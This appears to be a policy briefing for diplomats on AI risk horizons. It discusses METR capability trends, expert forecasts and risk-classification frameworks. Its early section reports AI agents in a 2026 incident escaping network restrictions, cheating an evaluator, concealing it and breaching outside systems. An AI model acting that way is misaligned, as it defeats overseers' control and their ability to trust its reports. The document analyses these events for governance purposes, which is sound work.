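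A disaster can quickly change governments' minds. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, states adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents that September. A diplomat could reasonably prefer to wait until a disaster makes agreement possible, provided that states would still be able to learn from it. People who fear an irreversible catastrophe deny that they would. The case for waiting therefore depends largely on whether smaller incidents, which states can survive and study, will come first. It also helps to have a draft agreement ready.

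### What happened at Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face may have been such an incident. The fullest account by a UN body is the September 2026 brief accompanying *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past restrictions on their network access and communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, all without a human directing the individual steps.

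The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period investigators examined, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Some gave up their own chance of success to help the others, and called this a "sacrifice".

Hugging Face detected the intruder and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours. The known damage was small. Scientific American reported that the agents had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

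In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio explained why a breach with such limited damage deserved the Panel's first thematic brief. Researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow if an AI system had a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

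METR's investigators thought the agents' main goal in this case was to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. Nothing suggests they were seeking power or trying to hurt anyone. But an agent with a trivial goal can still do serious damage if it treats other people's computers as a means to achieve it.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on how strictly one applies the Panel's definition. OpenAI failed for weeks to constrain its agents, but people did stop them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, from a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By Hammond's definition, nobody has yet seen a rogue AI.

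According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the brief contains no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control. The Panel also did not accept that this uncertainty shows future systems will stay controllable. A delegation would therefore be misusing the brief if it cited it as proof of a coming catastrophe or cited the lack of an estimate as a reason to relax.

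The incident does support the premise that institutions react slowly. In April and June 2025, more than a year before the breach, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran exercises in which participants responded to a loss of control at a leading AI company. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

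### Careless security or a warning about control

A simpler explanation of the breach is neglect of basic cybersecurity, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI itself called the "default interpretation". If that is correct, the breach is a present problem with known remedies, and states can deal with it without a theory of superintelligence.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. In their view, if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces no norms, harmful shortcuts become the logical option. They accuse the Panel of blaming the model instead of the company, and of treating the agents' messages as evidence of human-like intentions when the messages are only plausible text. They think corporate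 liability is already reason enough to act, without relying on a scientifically contested story about catastrophe.

Tucker and colleagues are right that a company made the decisions that mattered, and the Panel did not deny it. In a passage they quote, the Panel explains that it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, which results from companies' choices about training, evaluation and deployment. Whether the agents had anything like a mind matters little to a government, which can judge them unsafe without settling that question.

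The Panel considered whether liability would be enough and saw difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care, and covering losses too large for a single firm. Liability deters least where the possible harm is greatest, because a court can make OpenAI pay for stolen credentials, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that crossed many borders.

The incidents at Anthropic fit the simpler explanation. All four took place in evaluations built by the same partner. Anthropic says that the evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the open internet. A correct set-up would have prevented all four. An expert similarly told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach at Hugging Face, but admitted not knowing the details of OpenAI's arrangements.

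The behaviour of OpenAI's agents is harder to explain in this way, because they worked around restrictions and concealed what they had done. Better isolation would have kept them away from Hugging Face, but it would not have removed their tendency to cheat and conceal the cheating. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI traces such behaviour to training, which can teach a system to earn rewards without doing what its developers wanted. More capable agents are also better at finding loopholes and concealing their actions.

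Both explanations could be true, since poor security may have given the agents an opportunity that their training led them to take. If carelessness was the main cause, such incidents should become rare once companies isolate their tests properly, but if training is the deeper problem, they should continue and become harder to detect.

Evidence on this point is limited so far. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. This suggests that serious breaches have been uncommon, but it is weaker evidence against concealment, because Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage of the search.

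### How quickly AI's abilities are growing

Whether incidents stay small depends largely on what future agents can do. METR measures this by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finding the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. A model with a task length of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In March 2025, AI models could complete tasks about an hour long. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

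At that rate, with a doubling every 3.6 months, task length grows about tenfold in a year. If the trend continued, models would complete tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish its next annual report for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, ten months after its first. Task length would grow about sevenfold between the two reports.

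Critics have questioned both the measurements and their relevance. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths were less certain, and a systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. For a diplomat interested in dates, an error of that size would make a difference of only about four months, given a doubling every 3.6 months.

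A larger doubt is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measurements with internal OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs in real use. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Gaps of that size would mean a delay of about a year and a half at METR's rate of doubling. But Naam also found that the gap is growing, and the delay could be much longer if that continues.

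Models are also weaker where nobody can check an answer automatically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is somewhat reassuring if a catastrophe would require long-term strategy and good judgement. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face mainly needed technical skill, which is where models are improving fastest.

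### Why the present risk is low

In August 2026, Anthropic argued in its risk report that the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

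Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Both sides of the dispute over priorities can cite this review. A government that wants to concentrate on present harms can point out that independent reviewers thought these models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while one that wants to act early can reply that a model's limited abilities protect people only until a more capable model succeeds it. That reply is stronger if capabilities are growing as fast as METR's measurements suggest, because the review covered the models of July 2026 and could be out of date within months.

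METR reached a similar view of a related danger, in which AI speeds up AI research until developers can no longer keep up with the results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

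Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses the threshold when its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, concluded that Anthropic already had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, Anthropic would still be well short of the threshold.

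### Forecasts from November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026) gave a much earlier date in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

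Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Within three years, models went from adding unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand, while AI companies mainly want a method that improves their models and can find one by trying many well-defined ideas.

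Two weeks later, the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects people to lose control within a few years unless someone substantially slows the companies down.

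The two disagree mainly about a feedback loop. Even with a fixed supply of computer chips and data, better AI could find more efficient ways to use them, which would produce even better AI, and so on. If the loop continued for long enough, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil doubts that the evidence justifies much confidence in this and gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

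Others expect events to move at least as fast as Kokotajlo does. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounded, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

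The early forecasts are not independent, so their number is weaker evidence than it looks. Patel and Cotra both rely on METR's study of Anthropic, and many of these forecasters discuss the question with each other. Their main disagreement is about something nobody has yet observed. METR's finding that models cannot design useful evaluations also counts somewhat against Patel, since AI research needs good tests as well as good methods. But Erdil, who has seen much of the same evidence and works at a leading AI company, still does not rule out an explosion of progress within three years.

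Patel, a well-informed observer, moved a forecast by several years in three months, and forecasts could move back just as quickly. Relying on any single date is therefore risky, and because states cannot open and close negotiations at that speed, they need a plan that makes sense over a range of dates.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on much of what to do. Patel reports that both thought their probabilities did not differ hugely and that the world needs a plan either way. They also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. But Erdil considers it too early to pause AI development. Preparing for an agreement and halting development are separate decisions, so a government can favour either without the other.

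### Whether the risk is still long-term

If the breach of Hugging Face was only a security failure, it is a short-term risk that states can address alongside other cyberattacks. Catastrophic loss of control would then remain a separate, more speculative risk that might still be called "long-term".

The label fits badly if the Panel's more serious concern is correct. In that case, agents already behave in ways that could lead to a catastrophe, but they are too weak to do great damage. The time horizon of the risk then is how long developers take to build much stronger agents.

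Forecasts also do not justify calling catastrophic risk long-term. Patel's date of 2030 is less than five years away, which counts as short-term on the Carnegie Endowment's scale. Erdil's median of 2040 lies beyond Carnegie's medium term, but talks that moved at the pace of those on autonomous weapons would still need to start in 2028 to meet that date. On Erdil's figures, a ministry that can accept only a one-in-ten chance of being late would have to plan for 2029 or earlier.

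## The case for covering every horizon, and doubts about dividing risks by time

Many writers on AI risk think governments should both help people whom AI is already harming and prepare for a catastrophe that could come within a few years. Some keep the division into short-term, mid-term and long-term risks and want governments to cover all three. Others think dividing risks by time causes much of the disagreement, and would sort the risks another way.

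### Covering all three horizons

Kurbalija wanted governments to address all three horizons and complained that the Bletchley summit declaration did not mention mid-term risks. Kurbalija thinks that long-term risks are hard to govern partly because they interact with the nearer ones, and that governments will have to keep revising the trade-offs between them as AI develops.

In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Heather Ashby, a foreign policy specialist in Washington, rejects the choice between present and existential risks and points out that both affect the whole world. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, but everyone would suffer if AI contributed to a decision to launch them. Countries that build no advanced AI therefore have a stake in catastrophic risks too.

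Ashby also thinks the usual list of present harms is too short, because mainly rich countries drew it up. In other countries, the list might include surveillance by authoritarian governments, financial software that keeps millions of people from getting bank accounts, and organisations collecting data in war zones without regard for privacy. Ashby wanted the UN and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, to take up both present and existential risks.

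This position long predates ChatGPT and the recent quarrel. Seth Baum (2016) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people did not have to choose between short-term and long-term threats, because some actions would reduce both.

### Judging a risk and judging its politics

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, explain how the two concerns could be compatible and still provoke such bitter argument. They separate the question of how likely and how harmful a particular risk is from the political question of who gains when governments discuss it and what governments neglect while they do. A diplomat could believe that loss of control is a real danger and still suspect that a company raised it to delay rules on deepfakes. Another could think the danger negligible but welcome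 the debate because it brings money for regulators.

For the first question, Sætra and Danaher recommend ordinary risk management, in which companies often place each risk on a matrix of likelihood and impact. In a tentative example, Sætra and Danaher rate human extinction from runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and discrimination by AI systems as extremely high in likelihood and lower in impact. Both risks belong on the matrix. Leaving out a real danger could be catastrophic, while exaggerating an imaginary one could waste money and deprive people of useful technology.

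They compare the task to running a chemical company that uses a lot of carbon-based energy. One executive worries about toxic spills and another about whether the business can survive in its present form. Sensible managers would work on preventing spills now and also plan how the business will change over the longer term.

The comparison is limited because a company has one board and one budget, while states have no common authority to settle their disagreements. Sætra and Danaher also admit that some critics would refuse to fill in a matrix. These critics regard the choice of which risks to measure as political, and some suspect the other side's motives. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who study present harms. Sætra and Danaher think the two groups might, at best, cooperate on a few measures that both want.

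They warn that without such cooperation, governments may manage neither short-term nor long-term risks. This could easily happen in a forum that works by consensus, where each camp needs only one sympathetic government to block the other's text.

### How the middle gets lost

A government that attends only to present harms will usually react too late. The University of Cambridge page *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* gives the example of algorithmic bias, which many people took seriously only after journalists reported on racially biased software used in parole decisions. As AI enters more important systems, such mistakes will become harder to repair.

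Focusing only on human-level AI, by contrast, gives policymakers little idea of what to do now because the scenarios are so abstract. The essay recommends studying the next 5 to 15 years, which are close enough for current trends to offer some guidance but far enough away for governments to change what happens.

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) tried to explain why few people had studied the medium term. Baum distinguished "presentists", who care about urgent, well-understood problems, from "futurists", who care about extreme capabilities and consequences. The medium term could be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too mild for futurists. Baum's more hopeful hypothesis was that some intermediate period matters to both.

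The evidence for this hypothesis was mixed. It was strongest for institutions, because they last. The UN Security Council still has the five permanent members it had after the Second World War, so an AI body that states create now may still be operating when much more capable systems arrive. The evidence was less clear for companies. Baum thought that AI would be harder to govern if companies could profit from each step towards human-level systems, but did not know whether they could.

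Military restraint that states promise in peacetime may not last through the first weeks of a war. Baum cites Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research, who recalled that the United States opposed unrestricted submarine warfare until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and then changed its position at once. Asked whether the country would keep opposing autonomous weapons, Schuette replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?"

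The concentration of AI power is a serious risk that both camps can overlook. It requires neither a malfunction nor superintelligence, since an AI system that obeys its owner perfectly can still make the owner too powerful. Its victims are also rarely as easy to identify as the target of a deepfake. Parson and colleagues (2019) had such effects in mind in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* when they described a neglected middle region, in which AI transforms societies while people still mostly control it.

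The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since measured some of this concentration. The United States has 75% of computing power and China has 15%. Models are somewhat less concentrated. In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable models (55% of the total), Chinese institutions produced 35 and the rest of the world produced 13.

Companies are even more dominant than countries. They produced 91% of those models, so they made many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. At some steps in the AI chip supply chain, one company has at least 80% of the world market. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC manufactures them and ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The Panel warns that such concentration could help authoritarian rulers and weaken democratic accountability, and that a country could coerce others by cutting off their access to computing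 power.

None of these figures proves that a catastrophe is coming. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated AI must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why society fails to correct it. A delegation will therefore be more persuasive if it can show where correction is failing. For example, it could point out that a small country's competition authority has little power over a foreign chip designer. Spreading powerful AI more widely would not necessarily be safe, because governments might find it harder to monitor.

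Experts, at least, no longer overlook this risk. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, 55% named concentration of power as a particular concern for democratic societies, ahead of disinformation at 46% and algorithmic discrimination at 41%. Several respondents said they worried more about near- and mid-term risks than about extinction.

### Replacing the horizons with dimensions

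Covering every horizon is harder if people disagree about which risks belong in each. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, the computer scientist Daniela Rus puts AI's effects on jobs in the medium term and the potential loss of human agency in the long term. Kurbalija puts both in the short term. Each view is reasonable, because AI can affect some workers now and many more later. But a forum that divided its time equally among the horizons would have to settle such questions before planning its meetings.

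Prunkl and Whittlestone would rather sort AI research by the four dimensions they found behind the labels: capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity. Each is a spectrum, so a concern can be moderately certain or fairly extreme. Capabilities and impacts relate to time, while certainty and extremity help explain why people choose one problem over another. Certainty and extremity often conflict because the best-understood harms are seldom the most extreme.

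This approach also shows that people can favour the same priority for different reasons. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, one person may focus on present harms out of a special duty to people alive today, and another because advanced AI seems far away. Evidence of rapid progress should change the second person's mind but need not affect the first. Two delegations that give identical speeches could differ in the same way. Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore ask researchers to state their assumptions and find out what motivates those who disagree with them.

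Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, think terms such as "near-term" and "long-term" are still useful if people define them precisely. They adopt Baum's definitions, which classify AI systems rather than harms. Near-term AI already exists, or developers have a clear path to building it. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI is anything in between.

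These definitions contain no dates. As Baum explains, the US Air Force plans to fly its B-52H bombers, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s. If it installed today's algorithms in them and never replaced the software, "near-term AI" would still be choosing targets in thirty years. "Long-term AI" could also arrive soon. The definitions are clear enough for researchers, but a minister who hears "long-term AI" will probably assume there is plenty of time.

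### Present harms that build up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has a different objection to separating present harms from existential risks, which threaten human extinction or irreversible decline. Kasirzadeh argues that present harms may be among the causes of such a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how one might happen.

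In the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, enormous disaster. Most discussion of existential risk has assumed something like this. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient, until an event that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The process has four steps:

1. AI systems cause local harm, such as a wave of fraud or a run of bad automated decisions.
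2. The effects spread through connected systems, such as markets and communication networks.
3. Different disruptions make one another worse.
4. Society reaches a threshold at which a modest shock is enough to bring it down.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it nearly impossible to hold a rational public debate, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. A world without these problems might have recovered, but in this one the blackouts crash markets that were already unstable. People who no longer trust any source of information riot, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

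If Kasirzadeh is right, work on present harms also helps prevent catastrophe, and delegations have less to argue about. But the story is a thought experiment. Kasirzadeh does not estimate its probability or say where the threshold lies, and leaves simulating the process to later researchers.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 disrupted economies and daily life everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies and governments recovered.

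Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to look for early warning signs, but acknowledges that the necessary monitoring systems still need a lot of development. Until they exist, almost any delegation could present its preferred issue as a step towards human extinction. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications, but this only partly guards against the problem.

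The two hypotheses require different institutions, and states would need both kinds. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons to guard against a decisive catastrophe. Financial regulation, in which many bodies each watch one sector and share what they learn, is the better model for guarding against an accumulative one.

The current division of work among UN forums is poorly suited to the accumulative hypothesis. The Global Mechanism can discuss an attack on a power grid, and the Global Dialogue can discuss job losses, but neither is responsible for examining how mass unemployment would change the effects of a blackout.

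### One attack on a power grid, sorted in two ways

Suppose an AI agent running on a model already on the market breaks into an electricity company's control systems and cuts off power to a million people for two days. Investigators do not yet know whether criminals told it to attack or it did so on its own while pursuing another task.

If criminals were responsible, the attack is a short-term risk in Kurbalija's scheme, which puts new cybersecurity threats in that category. If the agent acted on its own, the attack looks more like the long-term risk of AI turning from servant to master. It could also be called mid-term, because Sætra and Danaher place a gradual loss of control over water and electricity, as these come to rely on AI, somewhere between present discrimination and runaway AI. A delegation instructed to raise only short-term risks would not know whether it could raise the attack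 until investigators reported who or what was responsible.

The table sorts the two main possibilities by horizon and then by Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions.

| | Criminals directed the agent | The agent acted on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Horizon** | Short-term | Long-term |
| **Capabilities** | Existing AI | Existing AI |
| **Impacts** | Immediate | Immediate |
| **Certainty** | Fairly well understood | Poorly understood |
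| **Extremity** | Severe for one region | Severe for one region |

Sorting by horizon puts the two cases at opposite ends, although they differ on only one dimension, certainty. A delegation that used the dimensions instead could raise the attack immediately, because in both cases an existing model was able to shut down a power grid. It could separately ask for research into why agents attack without instructions, as some agents did at Hugging Face.

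The dimensions can also change independently. If the same method worked against grids on three continents, the risk would become far more extreme, but calling it "short-term" would hide the change because the risk would still come from existing AI and its first effects would still be immediate.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven dimensions that have more to do with causes:

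- intent: whether someone meant to do harm;
- competency: whether the AI succeeded at something harmful or failed at something useful;
- entity: whether people, AI or both were responsible;
- polarity: whether one agent caused the harm or several did by interacting;
- linearity: whether the harm followed directly or through feedback and cascading failures;
- reach: whether it affected outsiders;
- order: whether it was a first effect, such as the blackout, or a later one, such as riots.

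The possible explanations of the grid attack differ mainly in who or what caused it and whether it was intended. Chin links each explanation to measures that might help. If someone misused the agent deliberately, AI companies could check their customers more carefully, whereas an unintended attack calls for a study of what went wrong. Knowing a risk's time horizon helps a delegation much less in deciding what to ask for.

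But the dimensions are cumbersome. Delegates could argue over four or seven answers for every risk, and a chair would find it hard to schedule a debate on "poorly understood, regionally severe effects of existing AI". The dimensions are more useful in a ministry's briefing notes for its diplomats than in the title of an agenda item.

### Whether covering everything sets any priorities

The main objection to covering every horizon is that it doesn't help anyone choose which risks to raise. A delegation with three people and one speaking slot cannot raise everything. Ashby thinks governments should stop using limited resources as a reason to neglect either kind of risk, but does not explain where a small ministry would find the staff. Kurbalija expects difficult trade-offs but gives no rule for making them. If every risk belongs on the agenda, the chair and the most powerful states may choose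 for everyone else.

Sætra and Danaher partly answer this by suggesting that a government can cover a risk without doing much about it. The four standard responses in risk management are to tolerate a risk, treat it by reducing it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. A small state might devote most of its negotiating time to AI-assisted fraud and tolerate the risk of losing control of AI for now. This differs from ignoring the risk if the ministry has considered it and decided when to review it. Sætra and Danaher think transferring a risk suits companies better than societies, but a delegation could at least let a neighbour with more experts follow a subject for both countries.

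Their principle of proportionality requires effort to match the size of the risk, but the size of the risk is what people disagree about most. Suppose one danger has a 50% chance of killing 1,000 people, so the expected death toll is 500. Another could kill 10 million. If its probability is 0.1%, its expected toll is 10,000 and it should come first, but if its probability is 0.001%, its expected toll is only 100 and it should come second. A ministry could not work out from any past record which probability is right.

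Expert surveys offer a partial substitute for such a record. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the same five years, which put present harms and feared catastrophes on a single scale. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In each of three rounds, the experts could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers.

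The table gives the average probabilities of catastrophe by 2030 for four of the five risks the experts rated most severe. The second column gives the probabilities if governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks, and the third gives them if they take practical, cost-effective measures.

| Risk | No additional measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
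| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The fifth was false information, at 13% without additional measures. The list includes a familiar present harm, Kurbalija's main mid-term risk, and capabilities that people usually associate with the long term. So people can set priorities without first choosing a horizon.

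The survey is better for producing a shortlist of risks than for ranking them. The average severity scores of the top five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts for their three greatest concerns, the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 27% of the lists. Concentration of power came second with 23.5%.

The probabilities may also be too high. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, although they defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths. And the experts were judging risks to the world, which may not be the risks that matter most to a particular country.

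Diplomats can narrow the shortlist by asking which risks their governments could not handle alone. Saeri and colleagues note that weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation, and competition between AI developers all cross borders, so national laws may not be enough. A school system can handle cheating with AI, and a national court can hear a case about a biased hiring program. By this test, a small delegation should leave such harms to authorities at home, even if they are more common, and use its speaking slot for a danger that requires other states to act.

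## Does attention to one horizon take attention from another?

A government can address the risks on every horizon only if work on one leaves enough attention for the others. Many critics of extinction warnings doubt that it does. A 2023 essay in the magazine Noema argued that these warnings could distract "regulators, the public and other AI researchers" from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse of AI.

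These groups work under different limits, so evidence about one may not apply to another. The distraction claim is easier to test as three separate claims:

- people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms;
- journalists and politicians who take up catastrophic risk give less space to present harms;
- diplomats who work on catastrophic risk have less time and money for present harms.

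Each claim could also be true in reverse, with attention to present harms crowding out attention to catastrophic risk. Crowding out is not always a mistake. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* distinguishes people who have no capacity left to worry about a second risk from people who compare two risks and deliberately rank one lower. A ministry that moves staff from deepfakes to loss of control after studying both has made a deliberate choice, and it may be a good one.

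### Theories of limited attention

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. Social problems compete for space in the news media and other public arenas, each with a limited "carrying capacity", and a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. But the arenas are linked, so success in one can help a problem in another. For example, a newspaper story may lead to a parliamentary hearing, which gives newspapers more to write about.

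Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, noted that an American evening newscast lasted about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories. When researchers let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five. Zhu therefore argued that agenda-setting is zero-sum: one issue can rise only if another falls. Zhu tested this on news coverage and polls about the US budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. The results showed "both mutual competition and one-way attraction", so the issues did not all affect one another in the same way.

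Psychologists have a similar theory about emotions, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that worrying more about one threat leaves less worry for others. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used the sudden arrival of COVID-19 to test this theory and a "finite pool of attention". People's attention to climate change fell as their attention to the pandemic rose, but they did not worry less about climate change. An early version of the study (Sisco, 2020) concluded that "worry begets worry".

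British evidence shows the same gap between attention and worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*. On three of four measures, respondents thought climate change was as serious as before, and the fourth fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. There is contrary evidence from *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), which reports that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, though the effect weakened after 2020.

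Whether one topic displaces another may depend on how closely they are related. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) used 645.5 million reposts to follow users of the social network Bluesky before and after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States in February 2026. Users' attention to the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians tended to rise along with their attention to the new war. Most other subjects lost some of their share of attention. Nearly half of the users who had concentrated on Russia and Ukraine switched to the new war, though many later switched back.

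The dispute over AI depends partly on which of these cases AI resembles. Deepfakes and loss of control involve some of the same companies and models, so alarm about one could make people more worried about the other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this argument for AI worries in general. But few people are experts in both election law and testing AI agents, so a ministry that can fund only one post would still have to choose between them.

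### The experiments on public concern

The most direct test of whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

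Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

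Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In June they asked all three questions. If the distraction claim is right, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower.

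The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

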